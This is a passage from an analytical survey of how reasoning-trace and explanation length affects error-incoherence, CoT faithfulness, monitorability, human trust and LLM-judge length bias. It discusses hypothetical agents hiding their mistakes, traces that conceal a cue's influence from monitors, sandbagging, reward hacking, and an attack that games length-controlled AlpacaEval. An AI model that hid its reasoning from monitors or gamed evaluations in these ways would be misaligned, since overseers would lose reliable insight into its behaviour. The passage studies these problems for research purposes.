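Averaging several attempts reduces variance more predictably. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. If variance starts at 0.6 and squared bias at 0.4, averaging eight attempts reduces variance to 0.075 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.16. The remaining error is more consistent only because averaging has removed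 most of the variance. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

### Does inconsistency make a model safer?

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the ratio does not indicate how dangerous a model is. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely "incoherent" even though it almost never fails, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. He also argues that the "Hot Mess" paper defines incoherence technically but draws conclusions from the word's ordinary meaning.

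In the discussion under RobertM's post, a member of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. Sohl-Dickstein defended the underlying argument, replying that a model whose few errors came almost entirely from variance would be in a much better position than one with consistent errors, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between runs.

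That reply is reasonable for a goal that needs many runs to cooperate, but a single run can also do harm. Suppose an agent hides evidence of its own mistakes in three runs out of ten. If each run is scored by whether the agent hid anything, its error-incoherence is 0.7, so most of its error counts as random. Yet the agent may have followed a careful plan throughout each of those three runs. The team member acknowledged that consistency within a single transcript is a separate property, which the paper didn't study.

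The tests also limit what "bias" can mean, because a consistent wrong answer to a science question usually reflects a misconception, not a goal. RobertM similarly distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias that reflects what a system tends to pursue. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a meaningful gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. They worry that where such a gap exists, it would come to dominate the errors of very capable models, because both variance and ability-related bias shrink as models improve. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

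The evidence about model size is weaker than the evidence about length. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with small models trained to imitate an optimization algorithm, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so error-incoherence rose even though the larger models did better. RobertM thinks most of the experiments show incoherence staying the same or falling with size. Sohl-Dickstein weighs them differently, but both accept that the results are mixed.

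### Biases that persist with more reasoning

If longer reasoning replaced systematic errors with random ones, known biases should fade as models think more. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested this with cognitive biases of the kind psychologists study in people. It gave models from four families thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and sampled each combination ten times, making 12,350 calls. No model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned more, and no family's reasoning model was less biased than a comparable model without reasoning. The results give no sign that systematic errors disappear with longer reasoning, although the paper measures reasoning length by the tokens models actually used, which is less secure than comparing the assigned limits.

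Position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the list, may even increase with longer reasoning. A 2026 study found that longer traces were associated with more position bias in 12 of 13 configurations, with partial correlations of 0.11 to 0.41 after controlling for accuracy.

Controlling for accuracy still leaves differences between questions. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly half the time. One has two nearly identical options, so the model deliberates for a long time and then tends to choose whichever comes first. The other depends on a fact that the model only sometimes recalls, so its traces are short and the order of the options makes no difference. Length and position bias are then correlated across the two questions, even if they are unrelated among the attempts at each one. Controlling for whether each attempt was right has another problem,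 because position bias affects which attempts are right. To test for a relationship within questions, an experimenter would shuffle each question's options many times and compare the longer and shorter attempts at that question. To find out whether length causes the bias, the experimenter would also have to assign the reasoning budget at random.

Position bias also shows how much error-incoherence depends on what the evaluator varies. A model that always picks the first of four options gives the same wrong answer every time if the order stays fixed and the first option is wrong, so its error-incoherence is 0. If the evaluator shuffles the options before each attempt, the model's answers spread evenly over all four and the Brier version rises to 0.5, although the model still follows the same rule.

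## Are longer traces more faithful and easier to monitor?

Raising a model's reasoning effort usually makes its traces easier to monitor. It is still unclear whether a longer attempt at a problem is easier to monitor than a shorter attempt at the same problem, because most studies of length compare effort settings, prompting methods or separately trained models.

A monitor is usually another language model that reads the trace for something an overseer wants to know, such as whether the model cheated on a test. Monitorability is how well the monitor can predict such facts about the model's behavior. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses long multiplication to show how monitorability differs from faithfulness. A model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 may use this fact without writing it down. Its trace is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows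 the same fact can still follow the work. A faithful trace can also be hard to monitor if the monitor can't understand it.

### OpenAI's comparison of effort settings

The claim that longer traces are generally more monitorable comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that OpenAI published in December 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes the paper's 13 evaluations, which are of three kinds:

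- Intervention evaluations add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint at an answer, and test whether the monitor can tell from the trace that the cue changed the model's behavior.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use a property of the output that the researchers can check separately, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and test whether the monitor can predict it.

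The score, g-mean², is the fraction of cases with the property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the fraction of cases without the property that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the property and does not flag 90% of the cases without it scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

Intervention evaluations need to adjust for the fact that a model may give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. Suppose a model gives that answer in 20% of attempts without the hint and 80% with it. The hint accounts for 60 of the 80 percentage points, or 75% of the hinted answers, so the evaluation shouldn't penalize a monitor for not flagging the other 25%.

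The result on trace length comes from comparing effort settings. OpenAI says monitorability improves when its researchers increase a model's reasoning effort, and Guan and colleagues plot GPT-5.4's scores against trace length at different effort settings. Operators can learn from this what a higher setting does, but the setting may change more than length, and the result does not show which attempts at a given setting are easiest to monitor.

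The set of problems being scored can also change with reasoning effort. OpenAI leaves out problems where the cue had no positive effect, and a cue that sways a model at low effort may fail at high effort. Suppose half the cues are obvious and score 0.9, and half are subtle and score 0.3. If both kinds work at low effort but only the obvious ones work at high effort, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.9 even if no trace has become more informative. Reporting the score for problems where the cue works at both effort levels would prevent this.

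OpenAI also tested extra text that could not have affected the original answer. After a model responded, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. Giving the monitor the new reasoning as well as the old improved monitorability, especially for responses at low effort. This compares each response with itself, so neither difficulty nor a difference between attempts can explain the gain. But the question directs the model to what the monitor is meant to detect, and the same amount of ordinary reasoning might help much less.

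### Cues that have no effect

An intervention score means little if the cue did not influence the model. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the cue and 30 times without it, and estimate the cue's effect as

$$\widehat{TE} = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0,$$

the share of attempts that show the target behavior with the cue minus the share that show it without. The December paper kept every problem with a positive estimate. But when a cue has no effect, chance alone makes the estimate positive about half the time. The monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that doesn't exist.

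Guan and colleagues therefore keep only the problems where the cue's estimated effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. They split the attempts at random, using 18 from each group to choose the problems and the other 12 to calculate the score. Using the same attempts for both would exaggerate the cue's effect, because a weak effect passes this test only when chance makes it look strong.

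The split changed a finding about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. In the December paper, monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run. With the split, fewer than 10% of problems passed after about step 600, too few to report a score. The cues had mostly stopped causing sandbagging, so the monitor had little to detect.

Similar noise could distort comparisons between traces of different lengths. If a model follows fewer cues at high effort, the old rule adds more noise to the high-effort score and lowers it. The rule is therefore more likely to have reduced the length effect OpenAI reported than to have created it.

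Under the new rule, if a model shows the target behavior 30% of the time without a cue, the cue must raise that rate by about 30 percentage points in the first 18 attempts for the problem to count. The scores therefore cover only strong influences, and monitors may do worse on weak ones.

### Prompting methods and training limits

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, also varied length, by applying eight methods to one small model, Qwen3-4B. Four methods make the model write less, for example by skipping its thinking, and four encourage more reflection. The average length under each method correlated at 0.777 with accuracy and at 0.629 with how often the model mentioned a misleading cue.

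Each method supplies one data point, so these correlations can't show whether longer attempts under the same method are more likely to mention the cue. With eight points, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.629 runs from about −0.14 to +0.92. The methods also differ in more than length. For instance, asking a model to review its own answer gives it another chance to detect the cue.

Yang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.630 between length and "scheming", which they define as the share of answers that the cue changes multiplied by the share of responses that don't mention the cue. Scheming therefore falls when the cue changes fewer answers, even if the model mentions the cue no more often. For example, if half the responses mention the cue and the share of changed answers falls from 30% to 20%, scheming falls from 15% to 10%.

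Allowing longer responses during training, by contrast, was associated with lower monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems under three length limits. The average monitorability score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. The score fell most on programming questions, from 0.47 to 0.30, and hardly at all on general ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a generous limit encourages diffuse or repetitive traces.

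This is consistent with OpenAI's result because a training limit changes the model, while an effort setting changes how long the same model thinks. A model could become less monitorable when its developers train it with a higher limit and more monitorable when an operator raises its effort.

Xiong and colleagues also give a reason not to treat monitorability as faithfulness. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. Model versions with higher monitorability scores gave more weight to the prompt, and often less to the trace, when writing their answers. A trace could therefore score well because it repeats a cue from the prompt, even if the answer hardly depends on the trace.

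In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train three models to write less. The first set a hard limit on length, the second rewarded responses for being shorter than others to the same problem, and the third, L1, taught the model to follow a token budget in the prompt. They tested the L1 models at three budgets, for 15 settings in total.

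Monitorability stayed close to the original model's in most settings. When information about a user's views influenced the answer, no setting scored more than 0.08 below the original model, although some traces were up to 70% shorter. When the researchers added misleading cues to medical questions, most settings lowered the score by 0.1 or less, but L1's smallest budget of 512 tokens lowered every model's score by more than 0.2.

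The L1 results are the study's best evidence about length, because the same trained model answers the same questions under different token budgets. On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B's score fell little at 3,000 tokens and more at 1,000. At 512 tokens it scored 0.62, compared with 0.87 for the original model. On the questions about users' views, even the smallest budget did not lower this model's score.

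A lack of space probably doesn't explain the medical result, since a model can acknowledge a cue in one sentence. Across all settings, the loss correlated (0.68) with how much training had shortened the traces relative to the original model, not with their absolute length. One Olmo model wrote longer traces than a Qwen model but scored 0.49, compared with the Qwen model's 0.83.

Faithfulness fell more often than monitorability. To measure it, Lewis-Lim and colleagues had other models predict a model's answer to a new question, with and without its trace from a similar one. If $a_1$ is the accuracy of these predictions with the trace and $a_0$ the accuracy without it, the score is

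$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}.$$

A trace that raises accuracy from 60% to 72% scores 0.3, because it removes 30% of the errors. The score fell in 11 of the 15 settings.

Most of the loss came from less consistent answers. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60% of the time, no trace can help an observer predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time. One Olmo model, for example, predicted diabetes mainly from patients' glucose levels. After L1 training, glucose was still the main factor in its traces, but its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.12. Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and only 0.46 with changes in length.

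Some researchers adjust for length when they compare models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with a rival at similar output lengths, on the grounds that longer outputs are often easier to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) warns that DiffusionGemma's shorter traces could lower its score relative to an ordinary Gemma model.

Both adjustments apply a result about effort settings to differences between models, and the Olmo and Qwen results show that this may not work. Matching lengths could also mean running one model at its usual effort and the other at an effort nobody would use. It would be useful to also compare the models at their usual settings.

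### Difficulty and the role of the trace

Difficulty can confound comparisons of faithfulness, as it does comparisons of accuracy. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct answers from Gemma-2-9B, a model without reasoning training. They corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the written step had not determined the result.

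The corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy on the three sets was 87%, 75% and 58%, respectively. Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the mathematics problems and text in the others, so they ran the missing combinations to separate the effect of difficulty from that of corruption type. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

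| Corruption | Grade-school mathematics | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A changed number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty mattered with both types of corruption. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their regression explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of corruption. But the type can matter more than this on a particular task. On hard arithmetic, a changed number did more than three times as much damage as misleading text.

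The size of the trend is less certain than its direction. In a random sample that two people checked, the share on the hard reasoning tasks was 24%, not the 44% that the automatic labels gave, but still higher than the 15% for general knowledge and 0% for mathematics. A distilled DeepSeek model was an exception to the trend. It followed the corrupted step in 2.7% of general-knowledge cases and 5.1% of mathematics cases, although mathematics was harder for it.

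Harder problems usually have longer traces, so a study that pooled problems could easily find that longer traces have more influence on the answer. The test itself is also linked to length. When one or two steps remained after the corrupted step, 20% of answers were wrong, compared with 41% when nine or more remained.

Difficulty seems to have the opposite effect on monitorability. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability scores on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones, and on GPQA than on easier science questions. They suggest that a model that can't work out the answer to a hard question may use a hint without explaining how. Harder problems could therefore make traces look more faithful in a test that corrupts steps and less monitorable in a test that adds hints. Two studies that pooled the same problems could find opposite associations with trace length just because they used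 different measures.

Accuracy can also distort a measure of faithfulness directly. In 2024, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović found that accuracy was tracked by a common measure that counts a trace as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer without it. A model that can answer correctly without a trace will often give the same answer with one, so better models can score as less faithful simply because they are right more often.

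### A cause that acts on whole languages

Resck and colleagues found a strong link between low confidence and reliance on the trace when comparing languages, but no link within a language. Their explanation, the Reliance Hypothesis, is that a model relies on its reasoning when it can't recall the answer, which happens more often in languages with little training text.

They gave four small models the same questions in every language. On knowledge questions, replacing one word of the trace noticeably changed the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. So the models relied on their traces more often in languages with less training text, but when the probability did change, the size of the change had no clear relationship with the amount of text.

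Comparing the same questions in both languages supports this. Among knowledge questions with usable responses in English and Yoruba, replacing the word changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40. Adjusting for trace length barely affected the trend, even though a single word is a smaller part of a longer trace.

Resck and colleagues argue that a cause acting on whole languages should produce a strong correlation between languages and none within them. To see why, let $K_\ell$ be how much a model knows in language $\ell$. Suppose that confidence $C$ and reliance $F$ on question $i$ both depend on it:

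$$C_{i\ell} = c + d\,K_\ell + u_{i\ell}, \qquad F_{i\ell} = a - b\,K_\ell + e_{i\ell},$$

where $b$ and $d$ are positive and the question-level terms $u$ and $e$ are unrelated. Within one language, $K_\ell$ is constant, so confidence and reliance are unrelated. Averaging over many questions makes $u$ and $e$ nearly cancel, and the language averages fall close to a line with slope $-b/d$. The missing correlation within languages is then what the claim predicts, not evidence against it.

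Many other differences between languages could produce the same pattern. The best evidence that knowledge is the cause is that the trend was much weaker or absent on reasoning questions, because a difference in script, for example, should affect both kinds of question. But Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the range in the amount of training text, and the models gave usable responses to 97% of questions in English and only 35% in Yoruba. To guard against the link with accuracy that Bentham and colleagues found, Resck and colleagues tested the trend on correct answers only. The trend on knowledge questions halved and was no longer significant.

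The argument also contains a tension. If a model relies on its trace when it can't recall a fact, its reliance should vary from question to question, since even in English it recalls some facts and not others. Within a language too, then, less confident answers should rely more on the trace.

The study's measure of confidence may explain why they don't. It uses the probability of the answer after the model has written its trace, which may reflect the conclusion the trace reached more than what the model could recall. The median probability was 1.00, so there was also little variation. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the noise, which could leave a strong correlation between languages and almost none within them. Having the model answer each question without a trace would measure recall more directly.

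The same reasoning applies to length, because an intercept for each group removes any cause that acts on the whole group. Suppose a model's traces average 2,000 tokens at low effort and mention a cue 40% of the time, while at high effort they average 8,000 tokens and mention it 70% of the time. Suppose also that length and mentions are unrelated within each setting. A regression with an intercept for each combination of question and setting would give a slope of zero, even though raising the effort makes the model mention the cue much more often. An operator choosing a setting should pick high effort, but an auditor deciding which high-effort traces to trust would learn nothing from their length.

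### Repeated attempts with the same cue

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the lengths of individual traces. It examines 10,506 responses in which 12 open models followed a misleading cue. In 55.4% of them, keywords related to the cue appeared in the trace but not in the answer a user would see, which Young calls divergence.

Divergence had almost no relationship with length. The median trace had 4,276 tokens when only the trace mentioned the cue and 4,832 when the answer did too. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.064, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.53. Young compared the two medians within each of ten models and found no consistent difference.

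The 11.8% of responses that did not mention the cue anywhere are more relevant to a monitor that reads the trace. Their median length was 4,348 tokens, between the medians of the other two groups. This is evidence against a large advantage for long traces, especially since a longer trace is more likely to contain a keyword by accident. But the total number of responses corresponds to about one per combination of model, question and cue, so even the comparison within models mixes different questions and cues. A token limit also cut off about 6.5% of the responses, which may have removed mentions from some answers.

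A model's responses to the same question with the same cue can differ in whether they mention the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled 128 responses per question and, among those that followed the cue, calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions it. For a small Gemma model and a cue attributed to a professor, this chance was close to 0.9 with 16 traces. The paper interprets the increase in this chance with $k$ as a sign that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

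The chance of at least one mention rises with the number of traces $k$, unless no trace ever mentions the cue. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 traces would give $1-0.87^{16} = 0.89$. A monitor that sees only one attempt would still miss the cue 87% of the time. But this kind of data could show whether traces that mention the cue are longer than those that don't.

An experiment to settle the question would combine repeated attempts with assigned effort:

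1. Ask a model each question many times with the cue and many times without it, assigning one of several effort settings at random each time.
2. Use some of the attempts to find the questions where the cue changes the answer.
3. In the remaining attempts, compare longer and shorter traces for the same question, cue and setting. Record how often the monitor detects the cue's influence and how often it raises a false alarm.
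4. Compare the settings as assigned, using the same questions for each.

*Thought Branches* (2025) resamples a model's reasoning from different points in a trace to find where a cue begins to shift the answer. Adding this resampling to the experiment could show whether longer traces give the monitor more evidence of the cue's influence or only more text after the answer has begun to shift.

The comparison in step 3 can mislead because it includes only attempts that gave the cued answer, and some of those would have given it without the cue. Suppose the cue raises the share of cued answers from 10% to 50% when the model thinks briefly, and from 10% to 20% when it thinks at length. The cue then accounts for 80% of the cued answers in the brief attempts and 50% in the long ones. A perfect monitor would flag exactly those shares, so long traces would look harder to monitor.

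When a setting is assigned, the attempts without the cue show how often the model would give the cued answer anyway. No equally good correction exists for attempts that happen to run long, because the cue itself can change their length. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, misleading cues made the smaller models write less on average and the larger ones write more.

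## Do longer explanations help readers or only persuade them?

In the best experiment so far, longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Automated judges (language models that grade other models' responses) often favor longer responses too, but this varies by judge.

An explanation gives a reader reasons for an answer, and may or may not be the trace that produced the answer. Question difficulty can confound comparisons of explanations, as it does comparisons of traces. If a model writes longer explanations for hard questions, and readers can't check the answers to those questions, they will accept more wrong answers that come with long explanations, even if length doesn't affect their judgment. Readers may also take length itself as a sign of quality. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty,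 an experimenter has to give different readers explanations of different lengths for the same answer.

The experimenter also has to measure more than trust, because an explanation that raises readers' confidence equally in right and wrong answers has persuaded them without helping them.

### The same answer at three lengths

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (published in Nature Machine Intelligence; UC Irvine, 2025). GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each model chose its answer before explaining it, so the answer stayed the same whatever the length of the explanation.

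The 179 participants each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The explanations came in three lengths and three degrees of expressed certainty. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." No participant saw the same question twice, but across participants every question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the effect of length.

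Participants were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after no reasons at all. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect as if they didn't, and for the second comparison the ratio was over 100. (The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in a graph.)

Steyvers and colleagues also calculated an AUROC from each participant's confidence. It averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data favored no difference by about four to one. The models' probabilities for their answers had AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey. These AUROCs compare answers to different questions, which suits a reader who has to decide which answers to rely on and usually gets only one per question.

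The random mixture of "sure" and "not sure" probably lowered both of the participants' figures. Another 122 people who read the models' default explanations averaged 0.59 to 0.60. But the mixture should have lowered the figures most where participants had no other cues, so it can't easily explain why long explanations failed to help.

The participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. An expert who can check each step might gain more from a long explanation.

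The wording of explanations helped readers more than their length did. Steyvers and colleagues selected the trials in which the certainty expressed in the explanation happened to match the model's own confidence. In those trials, participants were better at judging the models' accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read the default explanations.

Readers may gain little from extra reasons because they mostly judge the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Missing steps were the hardest errors for them to detect.

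### Twenty-four readers and seven wrong responses

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that medium-length explanations are best for catching errors. They asked 24 people to judge whether GPT-5's responses to 15 critical-thinking items were correct. Eight responses were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had planted an error in the final conclusion without changing the reasoning. They sorted the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct judgments, with 95% intervals.

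| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 24.5 (12.7 to 42.2) | 54.2 (36.2 to 71.3) | 30.7 (16.9 to 49.1) |
| Correct | 71.5 (53.3 to 84.7) | 81.1 (72.2 to 87.6) | 79.5 (54.2 to 92.7) |

Participants clearly did worse when the response was wrong, but the study can show very little about the effect of length. The experiment is within-subjects, because every participant saw responses of all three lengths, but each item had only one response, so the comparison of lengths is between items. There were only seven wrong responses, an average of just over two for each length, so one obvious mistake could produce the whole advantage of medium length, however many participants were recruited. For example, if the medium group had two wrong responses, and 80% of participants caught the mistake in one and 28% in the other, the average would be 54%.

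In Friedman and colleagues' study, length never varies within a question, so the estimate is entirely between-instance. Their random intercept for each question therefore can't account for differences in difficulty, although they argue that it does. They suggest that future studies use responses of, for example, 50, 100 and 150 words with the same information. Showing each question with all three responses would allow a comparison of lengths within the same question.

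### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Evaluators often use language models in place of human readers because they can compare thousands of responses cheaply. In AlpacaEval, an early benchmark of this kind, the model under evaluation and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's response is better, and the average is the model's win rate. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

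Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used logistic regression to reduce this effect. They model the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\Lambda\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the logistic function. The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the general difference between the models. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the preference. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. In the third, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently.

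The length-controlled win rate is the model's predicted win rate if the two responses had equal length. The length term is then zero, and averaging over the $N$ instructions gives

$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_x \Lambda\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big).$$

Suppose $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is −0.4 and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1. If $\gamma_x$ is zero for an instruction and the model's response is longer by one standard deviation, the model's predicted chance of winning is $\Lambda(-0.4+0.76)$, or 59%. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to 40%.

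With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same prompts. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction was incomplete, as an older GPT-4 still went from 21.6% with the concise prompt to 33.8% with the detailed one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved another model's score from 23% to 29% by changing the requested length. Some of these gains could be real, since more detailed responses can be better.

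Dubois and colleagues estimated $\phi_{m,b}$ separately for each model from one response per instruction, so it compares instructions where the model wrote much more than the baseline with instructions where it didn't. It is therefore not a within-instance slope, even though the model and the baseline answer the same instruction. If the model is unusually good or bad at the instructions where it wrote much more, $\phi_{m,b}$ includes that difference, and a difficulty term shared by all models can't remove it.

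One attack that exploits this weakness cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the failures to shortness and predicted that the model would do much better at equal length. The adjusted score was therefore 25.9%, although the ordinary win rate was 3.7%. Penalizing large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ lowered the adjusted score to 12.2%.

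The length correction also removes any benefit from useful extra detail. Dubois and colleagues accept this because they regard the effect of length as a bias. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) instead does not adjust for length in its main analysis. Its persuasive explanations were longer because they described a benefit or what other people chose, so adjusting would have removed part of what the experiment was testing.

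### Length bias in judges since 2025

Many judges still favor longer answers, but some don't. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) had five judges compare 50 answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should rate each pair as a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias toward length |
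|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for brevity may be due to chance. When the shorter version was a truncated answer, each of the five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

Comparing model judges with people helps separate bias from a reasonable preference for detail. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer responses was 11.3 points stronger than the human raters', while Phi-4-mini's was 2.0 points weaker. When the humans rated two responses as tied and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time.

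Reward models, which score responses during training, also vary in how they respond to length. *PIKA* (2025) scored five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and found a pooled correlation of 0.31 between length and score. The same-prompt comparison is easier to interpret, and it shows that the longest response scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), five reward models chose between right and wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. When the right solution was a wordy rewrite instead of a concise one, the accuracy of four of them fell by 7.5 to 25 points, while the fifth's rose from 49.5% to 83.7%.

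Newer judges also give longer answers better ranks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. For the same question and judge, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for which model wrote it. But each model answered each question only once, and a model may write more than usual on questions it knows more about. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet known whether the longer ones are better.

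Length can persuade a model even when the extra text adds no reasons. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), one model tried to change another's answer and succeeded 65.8% of the time when it showed its reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with its conclusion, repeated to fill the same length, raised the rate to 70.9%.

### Do longer traces help a weaker model?

In *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used weaker models as the readers. They collected more than 90,000 traces from 12 open models on MATH, GPQA and Connections, a puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups. They cut each trace at many points, gave a small model the part before each cut and recorded whether it could finish the problem. A trace's "transfer utility" is the small model's average success over all the cuts.

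Roytburg and colleagues describe a tension between brevity and usefulness. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second for transfer utility with a median trace length of 4,931 tokens, while Gemma-3-12B ranked ninth with a median of 602.

The evidence for this tension comes only from comparisons between models, and it depends on the task. Across models, the rank correlation between average length and average transfer utility is about +0.85 on MATH and +0.56 on GPQA, but −0.75 on the Connections word puzzles, where models that wrote more were generally less helpful.

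Roytburg and colleagues also scored each model only on problems it had solved, so the models' scores cover different problems. This may explain why the most accurate model ranked 11th for transfer utility and the least accurate ranked first. Suppose the small model finishes 70% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, whichever trace it reads. A weak model that solves only easy problems will then score 70%, while a strong one that solves equal numbers of both will score 45%. Ranking the models on the 902 problems that all 12 solved would avoid this mismatch, but Roytburg and colleagues used that set only to study reward models.

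Transfer utility also favors traces that continue after reaching the answer. Suppose two traces reach the answer after 500 tokens, and the small model succeeds only once it has seen that answer. If one trace stops there and the other continues checking for 500 more tokens, the first scores close to zero and the second about 50%, although the checking added nothing. A second measure in the paper is highest when the points at which the small model first succeeds are spread evenly along the traces. On that measure, two concise Gemma models ranked first and second.

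An experimenter could look for the tension within individual questions by sampling several correct traces per problem from one model and comparing how much the shorter and longer ones help the same small model. The closest existing test is the rewriting experiment by Wenlong Wang and Reid, which found a small and uncertain advantage for wordy versions of the same steps.
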